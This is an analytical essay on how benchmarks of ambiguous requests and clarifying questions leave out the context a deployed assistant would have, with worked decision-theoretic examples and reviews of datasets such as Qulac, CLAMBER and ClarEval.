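# Missing context in benchmarks of ambiguity and clarifying questions

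## What an assistant can see besides the request

A clarification benchmark tests whether a language model recognises an unclear request and asks a useful question about it. Researchers build such tests because people rarely spell out everything they want. When details are missing, an assistant has to ask or guess, and either can have drawbacks for the user. The typical test gives the model a short request with little or no context. An assistant in daily use, such as a chatbot app or a coding tool, usually has much more context.

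Someone who saw only the request "make it match the other one" would have to ask what it meant. "It" could be a button, a paragraph or a slide deck, nothing identifies "the other one", and two things can match in colour, size, wording or structure.

Now suppose someone types the request into a coding assistant. A stylesheet is open in the editor, with the rule for a Cancel button selected. Two turns earlier, the same person asked for rounded corners and a grey border on the Save button, and the assistant added them. "It" is the Cancel button, "the other one" is the Save button, and matching means rounded corners and a grey border, so the assistant doesn't need to ask anything. If the assistant could see the open file but not the earlier turn, "it" would still refer to the Cancel button, and "the other one" could be any other button in the file.

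The file and the earlier turn are both part of the *available context*, which is everything a deployed assistant can read besides the current message. A *stripped prompt* is a benchmark request presented without the context it would have in use.

### The kinds of available context

Coding tools document their context in unusual detail. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, a help page for Microsoft's code editor, lists seven layers that the editor assembles into a prompt each time its agent calls the language model. Besides the user's message, they are system instructions, the user's customizations, the conversation so far, editor information such as the active file, anything the user has attached, and tool output. Chat assistants have similar layers, with personal history in place of the workspace.

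A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's messages. It can specify what the assistant is for, whom it serves, and which format or language to use by default. "How do I cancel?" is vague in general but fairly clear to an assistant whose system prompt places it on a phone company's help page. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which other people's programs call the model. A tester who sends bare questions through the API is therefore testing Claude without the instructions that app users get. Copying the published prompt into the API only partly fixes this, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models and uses unpublished versions in other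 chats, including those with web search on. The published text also lacks the tool descriptions, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). He got a list of 23 tools by asking the model for it.

Users and teams can add their own standing instructions. VS Code recommends including a project's required test command, which settles what "run the tests" means in that project.

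Earlier turns mostly help an assistant interpret references and elliptical requests, such as "it", "the second option", "shorter" or "same again but for March". They also contain constraints that the user stated once and expects to hold. Some of this can be lost in a long conversation. For example, when a chat nears the model's context limit, VS Code summarizes the older part, and the summary may omit a detail the user gave earlier.

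**User history and memory.** *User history* is the record of a person's earlier sessions or activity. *Memory* is what an assistant stores from earlier sessions and retrieves later. Both can supply stable facts and preferences, such as where someone lives, what they eat or which programming language they use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. In its example, ChatGPT uses the user's location or diet to refine a restaurant search. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. ChatGPT searches a person's history only when doing so seems likely to help, so a detail in that history may not be used in the answer.

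**Open files and workspace.** Open files and selected text show what the user is referring to. If one function is selected, "this" in "Why does this fail?" clearly means that function. Microsoft says the chat assistant in Visual Studio, another of its programming tools, automatically receives the selected text and the active file. The wider project can show which conventions to follow. Microsoft's *How Copilot Chat understands and uses context* describes how the assistant offers to save a team's coding standards to files in the repository, where later sessions can use them. However, the prompt doesn't always include what is on the user's screen. In VS Code's Agents window, editor context is off by default, and elsewhere the editor may only suggest attaching the active file.

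The same help page gives the example of "How does authentication work?", which might lead an agent to search broadly or to ask what the user means. If the user attaches the file of authentication code and rewords the request to "Explain the authentication flow and identify where tokens are validated", the agent has a starting point. The example changes two things at once. The file shows the agent where to look, and the new wording specifies what the user wants to know, which no attachment would have supplied.

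**Tool results.** The model may already have the kinds of context above when the request arrives. It can use tools to get information it does not yet have, by searching a codebase, reading a calendar or looking something up on the web. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the English system prompts for one Claude model, gives the example "did my team win last night" in the prompt dated 9 November 2026. The assistant needs one search to find out which team the person follows and another to get the score, so it does not have to ask the user for the information missing from the conversation.

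**Date and place.** Many requests depend on the current date or the user's location. "Next Friday", "the latest version" and "this season" need a date, and "near me" and "is it going to rain" need a location. The same Claude prompt has a slot for the current date and time, and it treats location as something the assistant can look up with a tool. A stripped prompt may have neither.

All of this together still leaves gaps. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sort the context that a request may lack into attributes of the user (expertise, age group, location) and the scope of the request (which aspect, how much detail, what format). They write each item as a follow-up question with its answer. For "Is coffee good for you?", the follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes". They add that in practice an assistant could get such an answer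 by asking or could already have it in memory from past conversations. A missing detail is *inferable information* if the assistant can recover it from the available context, and *ask-only information* if it is nowhere in that context and must come from the user. For the same question about coffee, a user's hypertension is inferable if the assistant has it in memory and ask-only if nothing in the available context reveals it.

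*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), a benchmark about what assistants should do with remembered information, treats external sources as the authority on changing facts about the world, and the user as the authority on intent, scope and ambiguous references. This division seems right, but a user can exercise that authority in advance. In the Save button example, only the user could decide what "the other one" meant, and the user's earlier turn had made it nearly explicit.

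### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An *ambiguous request* has two or more readings that call for different responses. An *underspecified request* does not settle what the user wants, even when combined with the information at hand. People use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters here because only underspecification is defined in terms of the information at hand.

In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) explain that an ambiguous sentence has several readings, while an underspecified one sometimes has a single reading with information missing. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous, since the telescope may be in Andrei's hand or in the bag. "Don't spend too much" has one reading but doesn't specify what the listener should not spend. They also count every ambiguous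 sentence as underspecified, because choosing the right reading takes information from outside the language.

*Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics*, a paper on how context fixes interpretation, treats the choice between ambiguity and underspecification as largely arbitrary when all the readings could be listed. It requires underspecification only when the list would be endless. For example, an "elephant pen" could be a pen shaped like an elephant, a pen with elephants printed on it, or the pen that the speaker picked up while pretending to be an elephant. No dictionary could include that last sense, but anyone who was in the room would understand it immediately.

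For assistants that take actions, a more useful distinction is the one She, Liang and Kang (2026) draw in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* between ambiguity, which is a property of language, and underspecification, which arises between a request and its context. In their definition, a request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together cannot determine which sequence of actions the user intended. The same words may therefore be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or telling the user about it. An agent that simply pays has no evidence for that reading. A standing instruction to pay anything under $50 from a named friend could supply that evidence, even though the word "handle" would be no more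 precise.

This usage differs in one respect from that of linguists such as Wildenburg and colleagues, for whom an ambiguous sentence is underspecified by definition. On the relational definition, an ambiguous request is no longer underspecified once the context makes clear which reading is meant. For example, "Make it match the other one" is still ambiguous when the stylesheet is open, but the assistant has no reason to ask what it means.

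Context can also make a clear request unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. The sentence has only one meaning, but it doesn't specify which sister. Similarly, "Send the file to Sarah" is clear until the assistant finds two Sarahs in the address book. The wording alone therefore can't show whether the assistant needs to ask a question, because context can add uncertainty as well as remove it.

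### How a clarification benchmark runs

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) clearly shows the steps of the usual procedure. It starts from existing collections of ambiguous questions about general facts, databases and charts.

The *prompt* is one of these questions, plus any data the task needs. The model gets no warning that the question is ambiguous.

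Dutta and colleagues label a query as ambiguous or not based on the query itself. They write $\mathcal{A}(q)$ for the set of valid solutions consistent with a query $q$, and call the query ambiguous when $|\mathcal{A}(q)| > 1$. For each intended solution, they write a hidden preference set $P$, the smallest set of specifications that rules out every other solution. For a request about the performance of senior staff, $P$ might specify how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, rank or joining date, and where the cut-off lies. Each ambiguous query yields one test item per interpretation, so that the test does not favour a particular kind of user.

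The *model response* at each turn is either an attempted answer or a clarifying question.

A *simulated user*, a program that replies in place of a person, handles both. Here it runs on a language model and may reveal only items from $P$. If the tested model attempts an answer that violates a preference, the simulated user states that preference. If the model asks about something in $P$, the simulated user supplies it, and if the question concerns nothing in $P$, it replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". The exchange ends when the answer fits $P$, or after ten turns. Dutta and colleagues want to control what information enters the conversation and when, and a freely improvising simulator tends to invent preferences or reveal too much. They say openly that they do not aim to imitate real people.

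The *score* combines task accuracy with three counts of things that would annoy a user: incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The penalty for irrelevant questions grows as the conversation goes on. If $\mathcal{I}(q)$ is the number of sensible interpretations and $r(t)$ the number of preferences already settled by turn $t$, each irrelevant question costs

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{I}(q)^{\,1 - r(t)/|P|}}$$

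With four interpretations and two preferences, the penalty for an irrelevant question is a quarter of a point at the start, half a point once one preference is settled, and a full point once both are.

Some simpler clarification benchmarks stop after the first response and check whether it contains a question, while others ask the model directly whether a query is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes a test of the second kind, with and without retrieved text alongside the query.

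### What the procedure leaves out

The formula $\mathcal{A}(q)$ takes only the query as an argument. The relational definition of underspecification would also need the available context $c$, giving something like $\mathcal{A}(q, c)$. Omitting the context causes two problems.

A benchmark can label a request ambiguous when the context available in use would settle it. Suppose a test contained "make it match the other one" without its context, and put the Cancel button, the Save button and the border style in the hidden preference set $P$. A model that asked three questions would score well, because the request is ambiguous on its own and each question targets something in $P$. In the editor, with the file open and the earlier turn in view, the same questions would be *over-asking*, meaning asking the user for something already stated or recoverable from the available context.

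The other problem is that the score doesn't show whether the model looked for context before it asked. Two assistants might both reply "Which button do you mean?", one after searching the workspace and past conversations and finding five candidates, the other without opening anything. A user would want the first assistant, but a stripped test has nothing to open, so the two transcripts are identical. The same problem affects answers given without a question. In use, such an answer may rest on evidence from the context, or it may be a *silent assumption*, where the assistant acts on one reading of an unclear request without telling the user. A stripped test removes the evidence needed to distinguish the two.

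The repeated-question count in Dutta and colleagues' scheme comes closest to checking this, because it penalises a model for asking about something the simulated user has already revealed. But the count covers only the test conversation, which begins with the stripped prompt.

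## Why removing context can change the right response

A clarifying question costs the user a little time whatever the answer. A guess costs nothing if it is right, and usually much more than a question if it is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading of a request, $L$ the user's loss from a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question. An assistant that acts on the likeliest reading loses $(1-p)L$ on average, so it should ask when

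$$(1-p)L > c$$

Context mostly works through $p$, by making one reading much likelier than the others.

### The rule applied to one request

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to "normalize" a feature (here, a column of numbers in a dataset). This could mean min-max scaling, which fits the values into a fixed range such as 0 to 1, or z-scores, which express each value as a number of standard deviations from the mean. In earlier sessions, the user consistently preferred z-scores.

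Suppose a wrong choice wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and a clarifying question takes 1 minute. An assistant that sees only the request has no reason to favour either reading, so its probability of guessing right is $p = 0.5$. Guessing would waste 5 minutes on average, so it should ask. An assistant that has read the history might put $p$ at 0.95. Guessing would then waste half a minute on average, so it should act without asking.

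The right response switches from asking to guessing at $p = 1 - c/L$, which is 0.9 with these numbers. Context that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore doesn't change the right response. Neither does context that raises it to 0.95 if a mistake is serious enough. If the column is used in an overnight training run and the wrong scaling wastes eight hours, a guess at $p = 0.95$ loses 24 minutes on average, and the assistant should check with the user first.

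The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out a general version for language models. The assistant has a belief $b$, meaning a set of probabilities over what the user might want, and $V(b)$ is the expected utility of its best action under that belief. A question $q$ can get various answers $y$, each of which would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of the question is

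$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the assistant asks if this exceeds $c$. The short rule follows if a right guess has utility 0, a wrong one has utility $-L$, and the answer removes all doubt. That last assumption flatters questions. If the assistant asks something vague and the reply only lifts $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the question saves 3 minutes instead of 5.

The short rule also covers only what the user means. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if its answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its possible actions. For example, an agent may have worked out that "handle this payment request" means paying it but still need permission to pay.

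The loss $L$ depends on what happens after a wrong guess. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise earlier work for assuming that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. They let simulated users correct a wrong answer with little effort, and under their method asking then often had no advantage over answering and taking the correction. If our user sees the wrong scaling immediately and types "z-scores, please", $L$ might be 2 minutes, and at $p = 0.5$ guessing takes as much time on average as asking. But a user who never looks at the scaled column won't correct it, and the eventual loss could be far more than 10 minutes.

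A question's value can also depend on facts that have nothing to do with its wording. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) computed this value exactly for planning tasks in which an operator knows things that the records omit. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The records give 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today's deadline is 10:00. An optimization solver calculates how much the safest available plan could lose if the agent doesn't know this, on a scale from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The figure is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records but 0.007 for one that already knows every other missing fact, so the second agent would gain little by asking about the return time. For another missing fact, a 25-minute limit on each ride, the figure rises from 0 with the records alone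 to 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. Removing context can therefore make a question look more or less valuable than it would be to an agent with that context.

### Looking before asking

So far the history has simply been there or not. In practice the assistant often has to decide whether to go and read it. Suppose that looking costs 0.1 minutes, and let $r$ be the chance that the history settles the matter, in the sense of lifting $p$ to 0.95. If it does, the assistant acts and expects to lose 0.5. If it doesn't, the assistant asks and loses 1. Looking first therefore costs

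$$0.1 + 0.5r + (1 - r)$$

Asking at once takes 1 minute, so looking first is better when $r$ exceeds 0.2. This threshold is the time looking takes (0.1 minutes) divided by the time a successful look saves (0.5 minutes). If the search took 0.6 minutes, no value of $r$ would justify it.

If a user has asked the same assistant for data cleaning all month, $r$ is probably well above 0.2. In a stripped prompt, $r$ is zero because there is nothing to read. Looking first then takes 1.1 minutes and asking immediately takes 1, so the best policy is to ask without looking. Tuning an assistant on such prompts would give it no reason to look, and a slight reason not to if looking were penalized at all.

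### What a stripped score cannot identify

Suppose 100 requests are all unclear from their wording, but the available context makes 60 of them clear. Consider three models. The *asker* always asks. The *checker* reads the context and asks only if the request is still unclear. The *guesser* reads the context but never asks. Each model gets a point every time it chooses correctly between asking and acting. The table also converts these choices into minutes, using the times from the normalize example for every request. All the figures are illustrative.

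| Model | Points, stripped | Points, with context | Minutes lost with context, $L = 10$ | Minutes lost with context, $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Checker | 100 | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| Guesser | 0 | 60 | 240 | 56 |

On stripped prompts the checker has no context to read, so it asks every time and gets the same score as the asker, just as the two assistants both replied "Which button do you mean?" A model that asks when there is no context and acts when there is any would also score 100 on the stripped test, but 60 with context. So a model with a perfect stripped score could score 40, 60 or 100 in use.

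The asker leads the guesser 100 to 0 on stripped prompts but trails 40 to 60 with context. Whether the ranking reverses depends on how many requests the context settles. If it settles $s$ out of 100, the asker scores $100 - s$ and the guesser scores $s$, so the guesser leads whenever $s$ is above 50. A stripped test contains no information about $s$.

Scoring by points counts a needless question and an unwarranted guess as equally bad, but when $L$ is 10 minutes, the needless question wastes half a minute and the unwarranted guess wastes four. By that measure the guesser is by far the worst of the three models even with context, and a developer choosing between it and the asker should take the asker. If corrections are quick and $L$ is 2 minutes, the guesser does as well as the checker. Restoring the context is therefore necessary to tell these models apart, but ranking them fairly also requires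 judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Regret against a reference planner

Some researchers have built such costs into the score. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which scores a whole conversation. A model earns 1 if it ends up with the reading that the simulated user has in mind and 0 otherwise. The benchmark subtracts a charge for every token the model writes, along with penalties for things like questions that target no real ambiguity or questions after the matter is clear. *Regret* is the gap between this reward and the reward of a reference planner, a program that plays the same game well:

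$$\mathrm{Regret}_x(\pi) = \mathcal{R}_x(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathcal{R}_x(\pi)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\pi$ is the tested model's behavior, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the planner's. A normalized version divides the regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A value near 0 means the model did about as well as the planner, and a value near 1 means it did about as well as the best immediate answer.

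Unlike a success rate, this scoring accounts for wasted turns and tokens. GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the intended reading about 79% of the time on open-domain questions, but GPT 4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and received a reward of 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.1 turns and received 0.44. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time but received a reward of −4.2 because it averaged four turns and used a huge number of tokens.

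The calculation assumes that the model has only the question and the dialogue so far. It also treats every candidate reading as equally likely, since the benchmark draws the hidden intent uniformly from the list. The planner uses that list and the details that distinguish its entries, but the tested model gets neither, so some of a model's regret may come from having less information than the planner.

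Equal probabilities suit the requests that Ta and colleagues kept. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because one reading dominates, and "What is the population of Rejowiec?" because a reader would need the hidden documents to know that several places have that name. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because a reader can tell from the name that there may be more than one. This filter is reasonable for testing whether models notice visible ambiguity, but it also removes the cases where context usually matters, either because one reading is already much likelier than the rest or because a clear request turns out to have two matches, like the two Sarahs in the address book.

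In the normalize example, the uniform assumption changes which response has regret. Let a right guess earn 1 and a question subtract 0.1, which keeps the earlier ratio of penalty to loss. With equal probabilities, acting at once earns 0.5 and asking earns 0.9, so a model that guesses has a regret of 0.4. With the 0.95 probability that the user's history supports, acting earns 0.95 and asking still earns 0.9, so a model that asks has a regret of 0.05. The definition of regret allows this correction, but Ta and colleagues would have to replace the uniform probabilities with ones that depend on the context, and give both the planner and the model a low-penalty action for reading it.

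### Counterfactual information gain

RegretBench judges a conversation once it is over. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, wanted to credit individual questions while training a model to ask them. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of a language model, which training does not alter, scores the correct answer $y^*$ twice. It does so once with the full conversation $h$ and once with the user's reply $u$ blanked out:

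$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

Li and colleagues call this *counterfactual information gain*. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with columns for 2018 and 2019. One model asked for "more context", received a rephrasing of the question, and answered wrongly. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure.

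The conversation $h$ includes the original question and any document that came with it, so the measure can take context into account, which RegretBench's uniform probabilities can't do. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is $\log(0.95/0.5)$, or about 0.64. If $h$ also includes user history that has already raised the probability to 0.95, the same reply might raise it only to 0.97, for a gain of about 0.02. A clarifying question whose answer is already in the context therefore scores close to zero, provided that whoever built the training data included that context.

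But the information gain mainly teaches the model what to ask. CIGAsk relies on a bonus tied to the dataset's own label to teach it whether to ask at all. If the label is "ambiguous", the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the label is "clear", it loses 0.3 for asking. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions, down from 87%. When they removed the information gain instead, the figure fell only to 76%. A label that an annotator assigned without seeing the user's history would therefore still reward a question that the history had made pointless. In the example above, the information gain would contribute about 0.006 after weighting, compared with 0.3 from the label, before the training procedure rescales the two.

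CIGAsk's training relies on the correct answer, the ambiguity label, and a simulated user who knows the true intent and cooperates. In use, the trained model has only the conversation and any accompanying documents. The measure also leaves out $L$ and $c$, so a reply that doubles the probability of the right answer gets the same credit whether a mistake wastes ten seconds or a day. Dong and colleagues make this complaint about information-based methods generally, and illustrate it with two guessing games that have the same penalty per question. The agent earns a reward of 1 for naming an animal in the first game and 10 for diagnosing a disease in the second. An agent that weighs the stakes keeps asking in the second game after a fixed confidence threshold would have made it stop.

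### Missing evidence and unused evidence

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacked the evidence or because it failed to use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model along with a question. The context is *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. An error with sufficient context suggests that the model didn't use the evidence it had, which better retrieval won't fix. When the context is insufficient, the model should abstain or ask for more information.

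This approach assumes the least of those described here, because a judge needs only the question and the context that the model received, not the correct answer or any probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the judge, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The label depends on the question and the context together, as underspecification does under the relational definition.

Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context needs one adjustment for clarification benchmarks, which is that the context must show what the user means. They say that the context for an ambiguous question must be able to disambiguate it. However, for the question "What sport does Mia play?", they count a context as sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, because it contains the answer whichever Mia the user means.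 An assistant could answer that question by mentioning both, but if the user asked it to email Mia, it would need to know which one. Another of their examples is closer to what a clarification benchmark needs. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't reveal whether Ali lives in France or Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that it is France.

Prompts stripped of context can't test whether a model uses the evidence it is given. The experiments of Joren and colleagues suggest that such prompts would miss a lot. The models they tested often gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient. They also gave right answers 35–62% of the time when it was insufficient, sometimes from what they had learned in training and sometimes by luck, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence was there. Adding documents also made the models less likely to decline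 to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. These models date from 2024 and the rates will have changed, but this is roughly how the hypothetical model that acts whenever it sees any context would behave.

Trimming a conversation's history can accidentally remove information the model needs to answer. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, tested a policy that saves space by keeping all of the user's messages but only the last few of the assistant's. In some of their conversations the user states a choice outright, and in others the user accepts an offer the assistant made earlier. When the policy keeps the acceptance but deletes the offer, the remaining text shows that the user agreed to something but not what it was. The right response then changes from reporting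 the choice to reporting that it is unknown. Kim and Koch score responses against the full history, so "unknown" counts as a mistake, but they also record whether the visible text was enough to answer. Without that record, a correct "unknown" would look the same as a failure to find a choice that was in the text.

### When losses and probabilities are unknown

One objection is that an assistant doesn't know the values of $p$ and $L$. For example, it doesn't know that the user's history makes z-scores 95% likely, or that a mistake will waste 10 minutes.

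The argument about context does not depend on exact values. If asking a question takes 1 minute, asking is right at $p = 0.5$ for any loss above 2 minutes, and acting is right at $p = 0.95$ for any loss below 20 minutes. The history therefore changes the right response for any loss between 2 and 20 minutes, so a rough estimate such as "probably a few minutes" is enough. The tie between the asker and the checker requires only that the context settles some of the requests. A person who reads the request and the context can usually judge that, though some cases will be borderline.

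The objection has more force for an assistant that has to decide in the moment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that trustworthy prior probabilities may not be available, and that the probabilities a language model assigns to text shift with irrelevant things like typos and length. Their method has a model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. On a household-task benchmark, the method used these rough estimates to satisfy 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model that others had trained specifically to clarify, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

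Dong and colleagues ask the model to state its probabilities. These were reasonably accurate for guessing animals and less so for diagnosing diseases. The resulting policy matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by 1.36 points with a penalty of 0.05 per question and lost by 0.90 with a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, since it can decline to ask, so the model was probably overestimating what its questions would achieve. The experimenters supplied the rewards and the penalty, so these results are evidence about whether a model can estimate $p$, but not about whether it can estimate $L$.

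Without a procedure of this kind, models seem poor at identifying useful questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, whether or not a question would have helped. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the missing facts that affected the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

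Tang and colleagues' own measure, *minimax regret*, doesn't use probabilities. They find each plan's worst loss across the cases where the missing fact holds and where it doesn't, then take the smallest of these. This still requires knowing the losses, which they can calculate only because a solver has a complete model of each task. The measure also ignores most of the information that context provides. On the normalize request, the worst case for a guess is 10 minutes whether $p = 0.5$ or $p = 0.95$, so an assistant that followed this rule would ask in both cases. It would stop asking only if the history ruled out min-max scaling completely, which a record of past preferences can rarely do.

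## How clarification benchmarks are built and what they leave out

Most clarification benchmarks supply little or no context, largely because of how researchers obtained the prompts. Some collected short questions that were already separated from their original context, and others deleted details from clear tasks.

### Questions collected on their own

Qulac, introduced in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), came from research on web search. It builds on the TREC Web Track, a shared evaluation for search engines that produced 200 topics from 2009 to 2012. Each topic has a short query and several *facets*, the different things a searcher might want from it. *Guided Transformer* (2020), which trains a model on Qulac, reports that topics have 3.85 facets on average and that each topic is classed as either "ambiguous" or "faceted". Crowdworkers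 wrote clarifying questions for each topic. Other crowdworkers then received a topic and one of its facets, and answered the questions as if they wanted that facet. The resulting dataset has 762 topic-facet pairs and over 10,000 questions and answers.

The workers knew which facet they wanted because the task assigned it. A real searcher's earlier searches or the page they had just left might have revealed the facet, but Qulac records neither. In experiments on Qulac, one good clarifying question improved the precision of the top search result by over 150%. That figure was measured with an oracle that always picked the best question and a search engine that had only the query. An engine with the searcher's history would probably have started from a better guess, so the question would have improved its results less.

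Asking a clarifying question is nearly always right in Qulac, because most of its topics have several facets. ClariQ, the dataset for the challenge described in *ConvAI3* (2020), extends Qulac with unambiguous topics, according to *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022). Asking can therefore be wrong in ClariQ, but only when the query is clear by itself.

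*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses questions from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google before January 2018 (*Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, 2024). For 14,042 of these, annotators wrote each plausible answer and a more specific version of the question that matches it, such as "Where is the home stadium of Arizona Cardinals in the NFL?" Min and colleagues concluded that over half of the questions in NQ-Open are ambiguous. The task in AmbigQA is to find all the answers rather than to ask a clarifying question, but later clarification benchmarks have reused its labels.

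Those labels count the possible answers to a query, including any that the person who typed it would not have accepted. Someone typed each query at a particular time and place, often in the middle of other searches, but the dataset keeps only the words. *SituatedQA* (2021) supplies the date or location when the answer depends on it, and the system has to give the answer that is correct for that date or location. Because the system has to answer, SituatedQA can't test whether a model would ask for a date it already had.

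Some benchmark questions are hard to answer without their context. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) generates reference clarifying questions with a prompt that includes "Who won?" and "What's the weather like?" as examples of ambiguous questions. A phone assistant has the location and date it needs for the weather, and people mostly ask who won when they have just been talking about a match. When scoring responses, the same paper leaves out some queries because their ambiguity is obvious from the wording and the reference question is just a generic request for more context. This is reasonable for scoring, but the context these queries lack is often what a deployed assistant would have had.

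*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these collections. It contains about 12,000 queries from seven existing datasets and sorts the ambiguous ones into eight categories. The labelling method varies by dataset. A query from AmbigQA counts as ambiguous if it has more than one answer. GPT-4 labelled the queries from Dolly, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and people verified its labels. Linguists then reviewed every query with its label and clarifying question. In a final check of 400 items, two of the researchers judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

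This is careful work, but it considers only the query. Three of the categories cover missing details about people, places and times, which deployed assistants often have. For "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", the reference question asks about the mother's interests, which might be in the assistant's memory. For "Tell me how to reach New York", it asks about the point of departure, which a phone can provide. The category for unclear pronouns includes "When did he land on the moon?", and Zhang and colleagues say they obtained ambiguous pronouns partly by cutting the context to a single sentence. They conclude from low scores in this category that models struggle to use contextual cues, but the models were given only the cues inside that sentence.

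Slightly more than half of CLAMBER's queries are unambiguous, so the benchmark can detect a model that asks for clarification on everything. Several of the models tested, which date from 2023 or earlier, called most queries ambiguous, and the best of them averaged only 54% accuracy. But the unambiguous queries are all clear from their wording, and none is a vague query accompanied by context that clarifies it. CLAMBER therefore doesn't test whether a model asks for information it has already been given.

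### Clear tasks with details removed

Deletion gives researchers more control, because they know exactly what they removed and they know the right answer from the complete task. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 programming problems from the benchmarks HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and used GPT-4o to rewrite each in three ways, producing 2,250 items. One version omits the goal, one omits necessary constraints, and one replaces precise terms with vague ones.

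One item starts as "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key." GPT-4o rewrites it under instructions to replace technical terms with colloquial ones without removing the logic, so the tested model sees "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." A further prompt is used to compare the two versions and produce a script for the simulated user, which pairs things the tested model might ask about with prepared replies. Three senior software engineers checked whether the new version was impossible to solve without assumptions, whether it resembled a natural request, and whether the script matched the original task. They discarded or rewrote about 12% of the generated items.

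During the test, a rule-based program compares the model's questions with the script. If a question matches, the program returns the prepared reply. Otherwise it returns an instruction to follow standard best practices. The conversation ends when the model writes code or after five turns.

Li and colleagues count GPT-5 Coder's response to this item as a success because it asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the order only after some tangential questions. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But the clear task, as printed, doesn't mention an order either, and most programmers would take "sort by id" to mean ascending. CodeLlama-70B did roughly what the original task asked for, and GPT-5 Coder's question was partly about a detail that GPT-4o had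 never removed.

The vague version might cause no trouble in an editor. The empty function could already be named `sort_by_id`, a test could list the expected output, or the previous function in the file could sort customers by the same key.

Li and colleagues also had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 ClarEval items and a set of queries from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to test whether their rewritten tasks sound real. The experts used a five-point scale and didn't know which items came from which source. ClarEval averaged 4.12 and StackOverflow 4.25, and the difference was not statistically significant.

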